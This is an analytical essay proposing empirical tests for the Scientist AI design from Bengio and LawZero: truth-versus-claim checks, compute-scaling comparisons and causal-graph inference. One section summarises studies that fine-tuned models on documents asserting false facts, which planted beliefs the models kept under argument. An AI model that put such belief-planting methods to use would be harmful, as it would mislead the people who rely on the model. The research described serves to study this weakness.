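One premise is that, given enough data, the causal accounts with the most posterior probability will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. The world shapes people's beliefs and their beliefs shape what they write, so a single fact can explain many claims. Suppose ten sources say that a compound is toxic. If we treat the ten claims as unrelated and give each a probability of 0.5, the chance of seeing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Now add the latent statement "the compound is toxic", with a prior of 0.5, and suppose each source calls the compound toxic with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. The chance of seeing all ten claims becomes

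0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

which is about 180 times higher. The account with the extra fact takes longer to describe, and the prior penalises it for that, but only once, while every further source adds to its advantage.

A rumour can also explain why sources agree. If all ten sources copied one textbook, then "the textbook calls the compound toxic" explains their claims just as well as "the compound is toxic". Bengio and colleagues' best answer is that facts constrain one another. If the compound really is toxic, animals that swallow it should fall ill and measurements should show this, whereas a textbook misprint would have no such effect. The premise is therefore most plausible for claims with measurable consequences, and much less plausible for claims about, say, a dead statesman's private motives.

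Contextualization alone can't keep many false claims from misleading the Predictor. With the same numbers, each independent claim of toxicity multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. A Predictor that counted flat-Earth posts as independent evidence would soon be sure that the Earth is flat. To avoid this, it has to learn that the posts copy one another, or that the people posting them would write the same thing whatever the Earth's shape. The records include each source's name, venue and date partly to help the Predictor learn this.

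The other premise is that factual wording keeps its meaning in fields where the training text is almost entirely claims. The Explainer has to propose "X is true" whenever a source claims X, but this rule doesn't determine what those words mean to the network. They could come to mean "people generally believe X", which predicts what people write at least as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to survive because the same words also appear in measurements, proofs, translations and contradictions, and another meaning that fitted all of these would take longer to describe. In history or psychology, the intended meaning would have to carry over from fields that have measurements.

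This substitution is hard to catch because general belief is fairly coherent too. People who accept a statement usually accept its translation and its obvious consequences. The two meanings lead to different answers only where common belief and the evidence disagree, so a useful test needs many such cases.

### Minimal pairs and coherence

The most direct test that Bengio and colleagues suggest uses minimal pairs, such as a statement and the same statement attributed to somebody. The table illustrates this with the popular false belief that humans use only 10% of their brains, and adds a true statement for comparison. The probabilities it gives for three kinds of Predictor are invented.

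| Statement | Separates truth from talk | Repeats popular claims | Doubts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use only 10% of their brains | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Some self-help books say that humans use only 10% of their brains | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The doubter would look fairly good on the pair alone, since it gives the false belief a low probability and the attributed version a high one. The true statement shows that it can't tell true claims from false ones. A Predictor could also fail in the opposite direction, by giving 0.02 to both halves of the pair because it treats a claim's absurdity as evidence that nobody made it.

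Famous myths are a weak test, though. People have debunked the 10% claim so often that an ordinary model can probably get it right just by continuing the debunkers' text. Pairs are a better test when nearly all the training text on the subject is wrong.

Their other tests check whether the probabilities of related claims are consistent. A paraphrase or a French translation should get the same probability as the original. "Humans use less than half of their brains" follows from the 10% claim, so its probability should be at least as high. "Humans use nearly all of their brains" contradicts the 10% claim, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 1.

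Negation gives the simplest check. If a Predictor gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, at least one number must be wrong, because they should add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats such answers as prices that a trader can exploit. If a is the probability of the statement and b that of its negation, the trader corrects the first price to

p = √(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

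and the second to 1 − p. Here that gives about 0.60 and 0.40. Under the log score, the trader gains 0.043 whether the statement is true or false, and the paper uses this guaranteed gain to measure how bad the inconsistency is.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which suits a guardrail. If the Predictor gives 1% to "this action causes harm" and 90% to "this action does not cause harm", the sum is off by only nine points, compared with twenty in the first example, but the guaranteed gain is larger, at 0.050. The corrected chance of harm is about 3.2%, more than three times the 1% that the scaffold would have received from the first query alone.

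Anyone can apply this correction to any model by asking it one more question, so passing the negation check is weak evidence about how a system was trained. Larger groups of related statements are harder to reconcile afterward, so they would make a better comparison.

### What ordinary training already teaches

Ordinary training already teaches models, to some extent, which sources to rely on, and this somewhat weakens LawZero's case. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on made-up aliases for famous people. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the unreliable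 tag never did.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, but without questions to show which definitions were right. Afterward, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers had not told it what the tags meant, and the second round of training did not reward it for treating them differently.

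The effect was small, however, and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. It also mostly vanished unless the famous name came last in the definition. In one test, the model learned even more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. A network that has learned to rely on a source may also learn the source's mistakes. When the tags were good but imperfect guides, the model learned more from wrong definitions with the reliable tag than from right ones with the unreliable tag.

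*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests one reason why a model that only predicts text would keep track of truth. It examined news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned really happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that spots one falsehood in an article can therefore predict the next one a little better, which gives it a weak incentive to represent truth even without contextualization.

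Explicit labels work less well than one might hope. The closest result to contextualization comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which fine-tuned models on documents that asserted false facts. Some of the documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and false, and a longer version of the notice listed the false parts. Training on the documents made the models more likely to treat the content as true, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them directly. The notices reduced this effect only for egregious falsehoods.

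Training a model to accept labelled falsehoods can also change how it treats unlabelled ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept false facts that appeared inside a special tag in the prompt, then argued with the models. The trained models stuck to the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers also used the network's internal activity to measure how strongly it registered a statement as false. This measure fell from 1.46 to almost zero inside the tag, as intended, but it also fell from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements without the tag.

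The Scientist AI depends on the network keeping factual and attributed wording apart, so both results are evidence against relying on labels alone. They don't refute the design, because these models had no latent statement "X is true" to separate from the claim, and their training objective didn't require one. But they do mean that the design depends on LawZero's objective to keep the two apart, since labelling the text is the easy part to copy.

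### Coherent errors

A model can pass all the coherence checks and still be wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows how ordinary training handles this case. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the experiment and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

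He then measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest of these models, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Larger models of a different type, with up to 3.08 billion weights, showed the same contrast.

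Frequency mattered a lot when the errors were consistent. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. This is a small-scale version of the flat-Earth flood, and it supports LawZero's complaint about ordinary training.

It is also a problem for LawZero's remedy. Bengio and colleagues rely on the idea that truth allows a more compact description of the data, but the false rule was about as compact as the true one. Krestnikov also varied how many constants a false rule had to store, expecting the model to favour the truth more as the rule got longer, and found no such trend. Predictability seems to have mattered more, since the correct solution's share fell below 50% when the model could learn which error would appear in which problem.

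Nothing in Krestnikov's main data showed which of the two systems was right, whereas the Scientist AI's contextualized data would contain measurements and executed programs marked as facts. Even a consistent false rule for multiplication would contradict a calculator's output. If a Predictor learned from a few hundred such outputs to reject a false rule that appeared in 80% of the solutions, and an ordinary model with the same data did not, that would be strong evidence for the facts premise. The experiment would be cheap enough for LawZero to run now.

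Changes in wording cause a separate problem, which bears on the premise about meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests whether language models and probes of their internal activity still separate true statements from false ones after typos, negation or unusual word order. It concludes that the models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to their training text. If the Predictor had the same weakness, it would be least reliable on questions that nobody has written about in factual wording, which are the ones LawZero most wants it to answer.

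### The model to beat

The control for this signpost is an ordinary language model of the same size as the Predictor, trained on the same sources. The testers should prompt it to separate what people claim from what is true, and compare the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". They should also fine-tune it briefly on true-or-false questions, because the Predictor's training uses that format throughout. If the Predictor does no better than this model, the testers will have learned nothing about the design, even if both models score highly.

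A second control should learn to predict the next word of the contextualized records, including their attributions. If the Predictor scored 80% on a test of distinguishing what is true from what people say, the ordinary model 65%, and this second control 79%, almost all of the benefit would come from rewriting the data. Any frontier company could do that without adopting the rest of the design, so the result would be a useful finding about training data but a poor reason to fund a Scientist AI.

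### Beliefs that later turned out to be wrong

The test also needs answers from outside the training text. Beliefs that science later overturned are a good source. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked them to a bacterium, and doctors eventually agreed. If a Predictor's training text stopped in 1980, it would contain almost nothing but the older view.

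We can't fairly expect such a Predictor to name the bacterium. It might even be right to give the stress theory 90%, if the evidence at the time supported that, so we learn almost nothing from one overturned belief. A test set of only overturned beliefs would be worse, because a system that gave every claim a low probability would score best.

The testers could instead collect 300 beliefs that experts widely accepted before the cutoff and later abandoned, and 300 that were equally accepted and still are. They would then repeatedly pick one belief at random from each group and count how often the system gave the higher probability to the one that is still accepted. A system that only reproduces the consensus, or discounts every belief equally, would score about 50%. A system that gives lower probabilities to beliefs resting on a few weak studies should do better. With 300 beliefs in each group,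 a score near 65% would have a standard error of about two points.

This requires training models from scratch, because the training data of existing large models already describes the reversals. That rules out LawZero's cheaper track, which starts from an existing model. The cutoff date is also a compromise, because much more text survives from before 2015 than from before 1980, but science has had less time to overturn what people believed in 2015.

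Later knowledge can also leak in through the contextualization software. If that software uses a 2026 language model to decide which records count as facts, it may withhold that label from a claim about stress and ulcers that nobody doubted in 1980. The Predictor would then pass the test by using the hindsight in its labels. The testers should therefore fix the labelling rules by type of source, and check that the software labels claims that were later refuted the same way as claims that held up.

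A shorter experiment would test the premise about meaning directly. LawZero could remove every direct measurement in one field, such as pharmacology, leaving only people's claims, and keep the measurements in other fields. If the Predictor's answers to factual questions about drugs matched the removed measurements better than the controls' answers did, factual wording would have kept its meaning in a field with only claims.

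### Where to set the bar

A reasonable threshold is that the Predictor ranks survivors above overturned beliefs at least ten percentage points more often than the better of the two controls. It should also beat both controls on the withheld field and pass 90% of the minimal pairs on unfamiliar false beliefs. To pass a pair, it must assign a probability below 0.2 to the false statement and above 0.8 to both the attributed version and a true statement on the same subject. Coherence checks are worth reporting but shouldn't count toward a pass, because a system that assigns 50% to every statement and its negation never contradicts itself.

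A pass would be more informative than a similar margin on general knowledge, because a strong starting model or a well-chosen prompt would not easily explain it. As a guess, the probability of a pass might be 0.6 if the design will become competitive and 0.15 if it will not. A pass would then raise a 20% estimate to 50%, and a miss would lower it to about 11%. A pass would matter most for the guardrail, which will often have to judge code that an agent says is harmless. The guardrail would be useless if it treated that communication act as a fact.

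A failure by a very small model should count for less than a failure by a larger one. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, models learned which sources are reliable only at around a billion weights, so a Predictor with 100 million weights could fail even if the objective worked. LawZero plans to train larger models from scratch, so it could repeat the test at several sizes and see whether the gap over the controls grows.

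## Capability gained per unit of training compute

AI developers also run the same test at several model sizes to decide whether a new design deserves an expensive training run. For the Scientist AI, they would want to know how much computation it needs to match an ordinary language model, and whether that changes as both get larger. LawZero could start testing this with models it can already afford to train.

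### What a scaling law predicts

Developers track an ordinary language model's training by its loss on text it has not seen. This is the log score again, applied to the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a true-or-false statement. As developers spend more computation, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = E + a · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast extra compute shrinks it. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.

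To find the curve, researchers usually fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes with it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so with 10²⁰ operations, a model with 500 million weights can be trained on about 33 billion tokens, but one with 2 billion weights on only about 8 billion. Loss is higher when the model is too small to learn much from the text or too large to be trained on enough of it. The researchers take the lowest loss as the result for that budget, repeat this at other budgets, and fit a curve through the results.

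The compute multiplier compares two such curves. It is how many times more compute the new design needs to reach the same loss as the standard one. Suppose both designs have the same reducible loss at some starting size, and that the loss then falls as compute to the power −0.050 for the standard design and −0.045 for the new one. If the standard design uses k times the starting compute, the multiplier is

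k^(0.050/0.045 − 1) = k^(1/9)

At 10,000 times the starting compute, the new design needs about 2.8 times as much compute as the competing design, and at a million times the starting compute, it needs about 4.6 times as much.

Increases of this size are realistic. A training run of 10²² operations suits a model with about 9 billion weights, near the top of the range LawZero plans to train from scratch. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 10,000 times as many. Two designs that tied in LawZero's largest experiment could therefore perform very differently at the frontier.

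A constant handicap, such as always needing twice as much compute, is less serious than the one in the example, which passes a factor of 2 at about 500 times the starting compute and keeps growing. A better slope can also make up for a bad start, but slowly. If the new design initially needed three times as much compute and had an exponent of −0.055, it would catch up at about 177,000 times the starting compute.

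### Putting both designs on one scale

A compute multiplier requires a loss that both designs share, but the Predictor doesn't predict tokens. Bengio and colleagues outline a way to derive token predictions from it. For each token that could come next in a partial record, one can form the statement that the record continues with that token. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements together make up a next-token prediction.

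Suppose a record begins "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025: The Earth is", and the next word is "constantly". The Predictor might give "constantly" a probability of 0.30 and all the other tokens a total of 0.90. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1 because nothing forces separate answers to be consistent. Dividing by 1.2 gives "constantly" a probability of 0.25 and a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39.

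Asking about every token would be slow, since a vocabulary often has 32,000 tokens or more. Testers could instead ask whether the next token is in the first half of an alphabetical list, then split the half that contains the right token and ask again, until only that token is left. This takes fifteen questions for 32,768 tokens. Multiplying the fifteen probabilities assigned to the halves that contain the right token gives that token's probability, and the probabilities of all the tokens calculated this way add up to 1.

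Bengio and colleagues base their claim that the design loses no expressive power on this conversion. They add that the same architecture, data and compute would suffice, but they assume that training succeeds. A scaling study would measure how much compute successful training takes.

The converted loss could also make the Predictor look worse than it is. Much of next-token loss comes from wording, such as whether an author writes "toxic" or "poisonous", which matters little to a chemist. The list questions are also unlike the questions the Predictor would normally answer. The testers should calculate a second multiplier from the log score on true-or-false statements, after briefly fine-tuning the ordinary model to answer them. A Predictor with a multiplier of 4 on text and 1 on statements would be a poor writing assistant for its training compute, but it might still be a good scientific adviser.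 In both comparisons, the ordinary model should see the same names, dates and venues as the Predictor, since knowing who wrote a text makes it easier to predict.

### What the new design adds to the bill

The multiplier should count all the computation a design needs, including what is done before training. LawZero has published no figures for this, so we have to use hypothetical ones to see which parts of the computation matter.

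If a language model contextualizes the data, it uses about two operations per weight for each token it reads and another two for each token it writes, compared with six for training on a token. With a rewriter of 1 billion weights and a Predictor of 9 billion, rewriting adds about 7% to the training compute. A rewriter as large as the Predictor would add two-thirds. LawZero would only have to do this rewriting once, because later models could train on the same records. But names and dates make the records longer than the original text, and each model trained on records that are 30% longer needs about 30% more training compute.

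Latent statements probably take more compute, because the Predictor has to evaluate them during training as well as when it answers questions. If each record comes with four latent statements, and each takes as much compute as the record itself, the compute per record rises fivefold before counting the Explainer's work. Bengio and colleagues also require that a minimum share of training go to questions about harm. The guardrail needs this training, but it may add little to the Predictor's knowledge of chemistry.

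With these numbers, training the Predictor on a passage takes between six and seven times as much compute as training an ordinary model on it. Given the same compute, the Predictor would train on less than a sixth as much text, so it would have to learn much more from each passage to match the ordinary model.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect the training cost to be very different, because only the training objective and the data processing change. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that building a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the total compute. That estimate assumes the guardrail needs about as much compute as the agent. If it needed six times as much, the total would be seven times the compute needed for the agent alone.

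### How other alternatives fared

Researchers have already compared several rivals to the ordinary language model, which writes text one token at a time from left to right, on this measure. The best studied are masked diffusion models, which are trained to fill in hidden tokens in text. To write, they start with every token hidden and fill in several at once, which can make them much faster. In 2025, Nie and colleagues found that such a model needed about 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to reach the same loss, which discouraged people from training large ones.

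In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remeasured this gap by training about 1,700 models on compute budgets of up to 10²⁰ operations, changing one part of the comparison at a time.

| What Wang and colleagues compared with an ordinary model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, scored with the usual bound on its loss | 17.8 |
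| The same models, scored with their exact loss | 12.8 |
| Diffusion within blocks of 32 tokens, with the blocks written left to right | 9.6 |
| The same, with separate networks for reading and filling in | 7.8 |
| The same, with blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| The same, with blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 came entirely from better scoring. The usual scoring method gives only an upper bound on the loss. It also averages over random orders of filling in tokens, but people don't use random orders when they run these models. LawZero could easily make a similar mistake when it converts the Predictor's probabilities into a next-token loss.

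The change to blocks is encouraging for a design whose training steps need a lot of computation. It roughly doubled the computation in each step, so the models took about half as many steps with the same total computation, yet they reached a lower loss. However, smaller blocks make a diffusion model more like an ordinary one, and with blocks of one token it would only write left to right. Part of the improvement therefore came from giving up some of what made the design different. LawZero might be tempted to do the same if it could lower its multiplier by mixing in ordinary next-token training, but that would bring back the imitation that Bengio wants to avoid.

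Small training runs closely predicted the gap in loss between designs at a larger size. Wang and colleagues fitted their curves on budgets up to 10²⁰ operations, then trained an ordinary model and two diffusion models with three times as much compute. All three had losses about 1.1% higher than predicted. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, the gap between the ordinary model and the diffusion model with blocks of 16 was 0.262, close to the predicted 0.257.

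A result that holds when the budget triples may not hold when it grows a millionfold. In Wang and colleagues' fits, the exponent was −0.0659 for masked diffusion and −0.0618 for the ordinary model. If both held up to 10²⁶ operations, the multiplier would fall from 12.8 to about 5. With the older scoring method, the exponent was −0.0623, and the multiplier would be about 16. The choice of scoring method alone therefore changes the forecast threefold. Wang and colleagues warn that their exponents are reliable only within the range they measured, that they ran each configuration once, and that they used the same learning rate throughout.

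Loss also doesn't always predict what a model can do. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured multipliers of about 14 for an improved version of masked diffusion, 23 for a method that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, and 32 for a hybrid that can reuse earlier computations. They then trained one model of each kind, and an ordinary one, with 1.7 billion weights and 2.1 trillion tokens. The ordinary model won all six multiple-choice tests, as its lower loss suggested it would. After fine-tuning on school arithmetic problems, the order changed:

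| Design | Compute multiplier | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 62.9% |
| Masked diffusion | 14 | 58.8% |
| Random replacement | 23 | 65.8% |
| Hybrid | 32 | 33.4% |

The arithmetic test has 1,319 problems, so the 2.9-point lead over the ordinary model is only about one and a half standard errors and could be luck. The seven-point lead over masked diffusion is less likely to be luck. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on eight benchmarks followed the loss closely. Those benchmarks are mostly scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to candidate answers, which is close to what the loss measures, whereas the arithmetic test requires the model to write out a solution. A Predictor's loss may therefore be a good guide to how well it judges statements, but not to how well an agent built from it would work.

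The multiplier can also depend on the amount of data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models do better at first, but masked diffusion models overtake them when text is scarce and there is enough compute for many passes over it. The Scientist AI might have a similar advantage in fields with few measurements, because its training target depends on a fixed dataset, and more compute should bring the Predictor closer to that target without new data. A study that gives both designs unlimited fresh text would not detect this advantage.

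Early results for state-space models were also partly misleading. These models carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, so they need less compute to process long texts. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) reported that a state-space model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) then tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models kept up with transformers on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers fixed this weakness and beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tasks. The small-scale results correctly indicated that the idea was useful, but average loss did not reveal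 the weakness of the pure design.

Small experiments can also miss large gains. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and took estimates for others from the literature. Together, these explained less than a hundredfold gain. The team could account for about 6,900-fold once they allowed some gains to grow with scale. Most of this came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, with transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's loss fell faster as training compute increased, so its advantage was modest in small models but grew very large with scale.

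This precedent excuses a bad result in a small Scientist AI model only if the multiplier falls as the models grow. If it stays at 10 from one size to the next, the transformer's history gives no reason to expect it to fall later.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A scaling study requires training models from scratch, because a fine-tuned model's score depends mostly on compute used before the study began. Suppose LawZero takes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and continues its training with the new objective on 30 billion more. Even if the new objective uses five times as much compute per token, the added compute is about 1% of the total. If the resulting Predictor matched an ordinary model trained with the full amount of compute, it would be wrong to conclude that the new objective was a hundred times more efficient.

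Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the real Predictor from a pretrained model because their safety guarantees require it to learn what statements mean from contextualized data. But they think experiments in fine-tuning pretrained models could still show that the new objective makes models safer and better at reasoning. This is reasonable as long as we don't claim more than the evidence supports.

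A fine-tuned Predictor with a good score would show that the new objective can turn a model's existing knowledge into useful probabilities without destroying much of it. It would also show that the contextualization software produces usable records, which is worth knowing before paying for a larger run. But it would not show that the new objective could have taught the model that knowledge, or how the compute needed to teach it grows with scale.

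To isolate the effect of the new objective, LawZero could continue training three copies of the same base model. One would train on the contextualized records with the new objective. The other two would be the same controls as in the test of truth against talk, trained to predict the next token, one on the original text and the other on the records. All three should get the same brief training in answering true-or-false questions.

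The testers should make the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of records and once with equal compute. If the copy with the new objective wins with equal records but loses with equal compute, the objective extracts more from each record but needs too much compute to do so. Such an objective could still be useful where data is scarce. The testers should also track how the gap changes as training continues. If the new objective's lead grows, the model is probably still learning from it. A lead that appears in the first few hours and then stays the same suggests that the model has only learned a better way to output information it already had.

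Repeating the three-way comparison with new, untrained networks would measure the objective's full effect. LawZero's plan to use existing models as the baseline is hard to carry out, because most developers of downloadable models don't publish their training data. The Olmo models are an exception. It would be safer for LawZero to train the ordinary models itself, because it could then tune each design equally. Developers have spent years finding good settings for next-token prediction, so a new objective with the same settings would start at a disadvantage. The comparison would instead favor LawZero's design if LawZero tuned it carefully and left the ordinary one at its defaults.

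### A threshold for the multiplier

In a reasonable version of this test, LawZero trains all three designs from scratch, using from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per run. To pass, the Predictor should need no more than 3 times as much compute as the better of the two next-token models to reach the same log score on unseen statements at the top of that range, and no more than 5 times as much when the testers extrapolate the curves to 10²⁶. Both multipliers should include the compute used for contextualization, latent statements and the Explainer. LawZero should also publish the multiplier for next-token prediction, but a Predictor shouldn't fail because it predicts an author's wording poorly.

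Extending the curves that far is risky. In the earlier example with exponents of −0.050 and −0.045, the reducible losses of the two designs would differ by only 2.3% after a hundredfold increase in compute. If each measured loss had a random error of 0.5%, the projected multiplier at 10²⁶ would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so if the projection were 5, the true value could easily be 3 or 8. Running the smaller models several times would reduce this error with little extra compute, but only larger runs would show whether the curves bend.

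The test is affordable. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 NVIDIA B200 chip-hours for all 1,700 models. At the same speed, a run of 10²² operations would take about 20,000 chip-hours, or $80,000 at $4 an hour. Five model sizes for each of the three designs would cost about $1.2 million at the largest compute budget, and the smaller budgets would add much less. The new objective wouldn't raise this cost, since every design gets the same compute budget, but LawZero would also have to pay engineers to make an untested training method run efficiently.

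A failure on the first attempt should be weaker evidence against the design than a failure after a year of improvements. Masked diffusion would have failed this test badly in 2025, but by October 2026 a relative of it had a multiplier of 3.0. As a guess, a first attempt might have a 50% chance of passing if the design will become competitive and a 15% chance if it will not. A pass would then raise a 20% estimate that the design will become competitive to about 45%, and a failure would lower it to about 13%.

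Even if it passed the test, LawZero would still be some way behind the leading companies, whose private training methods are probably more efficient than the published ones used in the test. If a company's method were three times as efficient, a multiplier of 3 against the published method would become 9 against the company's. Bengio expects improvements in network architecture to carry over to the Scientist AI, because its objective works with any architecture, so part of that gap could close once LawZero learned of them. LawZero can't use the reinforcement learning that companies add after pretraining, because consequence-invariance rules it out. Scaling laws for pretraining loss don't capture what that reinforcement learning contributes. This matters least for a Predictor that judges scientific statements and most for a system meant to replace frontier agents, which get much of their skill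 from practising tasks.

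## Handling more hypotheses and larger causal graphs

Extra computation helps a Scientist AI only if it brings the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior. Many questions have several explanations that fit the data about equally well, and overlooking one of them can make the answer badly wrong, no matter how large the network is.

Suppose a company has a drug that lowers protein A and wants to know whether it will also lower protein B. In blood samples, the two proteins rise and fall together. If A causes B, the drug will lower B with probability 0.99. If B causes A, the probability is only 0.01. When the two theories are equally probable, the right answer is

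0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

A system that had found only the first theory would answer 0.99, and one that had found only the second would answer 0.01. Neither answer would show that a theory was missing. If lowering B were dangerous, a guardrail that had found only the second theory would estimate the risk at 1%.

Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in their 2025 proposal. Ordinary training gives a network the same score whether it spreads probability over several equally good explanations or assigns it all to one. Training toward the posterior penalises leaving out a good explanation, but only if training encounters that explanation. They compare the search to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. The altimeter gives the height of each spot the person visits, but it can't rule out a mountain somewhere else. As a partial remedy,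 they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that its search at least includes those.

### Why exact answers stop at about twenty variables

A causal graph represents a theory as a diagram, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a directed acyclic graph, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Two proteins allow three such graphs: no arrow, A → B, and B → A. The number then grows extremely fast:

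| Variables | Possible directed acyclic graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | about 2.3 × 10⁷² |

A computer that scored a billion causal graphs a second could score every possible graph of five variables almost instantly, but would need about 130 years for ten.

Better exact methods usually assume that a graph's score is a product with one factor per variable, and that each factor depends only on the variable's direct causes. With 20 variables, each variable has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets of direct causes, so about 10 million factors are enough to score every graph. An algorithm can combine these factors without listing every graph. Even so, *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for exact algorithms at about 20 variables.

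For larger problems, researchers have to sample graphs. The classic method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from some graph and repeatedly proposes to add, remove or reverse an arrow. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that makes the time it spends on each graph proportional, in the long run, to the graph's posterior probability. Reaching those proportions can take a very long time. If many improbable graphs lie between two probable ones, the method may stay near one of them for the whole run.

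Faster software helps with sampling larger graphs. On a benchmark network with 441 variables, Nikzad and colleagues ran the same random walk about 200 times faster than an older algorithm, which they say makes runs of trillions of steps feasible. But fewer than 1 in 5,000 steps on that network changed the graph, and a fast walk can still miss a distant explanation. Sampling graphs with 441 variables therefore doesn't show that they were sampled in the right proportions.

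### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Bengio prefers amortized inference, which does most of the computation once, while training a network, so that each later answer takes little compute. One version uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an object piece by piece. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022), which Bengio co-wrote, applied them to causal graphs. The 2026 Scientist AI paper cites this work as an early implementation of training toward a posterior.

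The network starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step, a filter rules out any arrow that would create a loop, and the network gives a probability to each remaining arrow and to stopping. The program picks one of these options at random according to the probabilities, and repeats until it picks "stop". Each run gives an independent sample, so the program never has to move from one graph to another.

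The network has to be trained so that its probability of finishing at each graph G is proportional to a weight R(G), the prior probability of the graph times the probability of the data if the graph is right. For the two proteins, suppose R is 1 for no arrow, 4 for A → B and 4 for B → A. The posterior probabilities are then 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so the network should stop without adding an arrow with probability 1/9 and add each arrow with probability 4/9.

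Adding up the weights of all possible graphs is hopeless for large problems, but training can work with two neighbouring graphs at a time. If G′ is G with one more arrow, the right probabilities satisfy

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

P_B corrects for the different orders in which the same arrows can be added. It equals 1 here because a graph with one arrow can be built in only one way. For A → B, the left side is 4 × 1 × 1/9 and the right side is 1 × 4/9 × 1, so both equal 4/9. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides.

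Now suppose the network neglects one theory and adds A → B with probability 7/9 but B → A with probability only 1/9. The loss is 0.31 for the first arrow and 1.92 for the second, so training strongly raises the probability of B → A, but only if it samples that arrow. With 20 variables, training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible graphs, and those it never samples add nothing to the loss. Deleu and colleagues sometimes added arrows at random to explore more widely, which makes missing an explanation less likely but still possible.

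They call R a reward and borrow several techniques from reinforcement learning. This doesn't conflict with consequence-invariance, because R depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset. The aim also differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which would only need to find the single best graph.

### How well the samples matched

Deleu and colleagues could check their method against the exact posterior only on very small graphs. They generated 100 data points from each of 20 random five-variable graphs, computed the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs, and compared it with the network's samples. The estimated probabilities of individual arrows, of longer causal paths, and of two variables being closely related all correlated strongly with the exact values.

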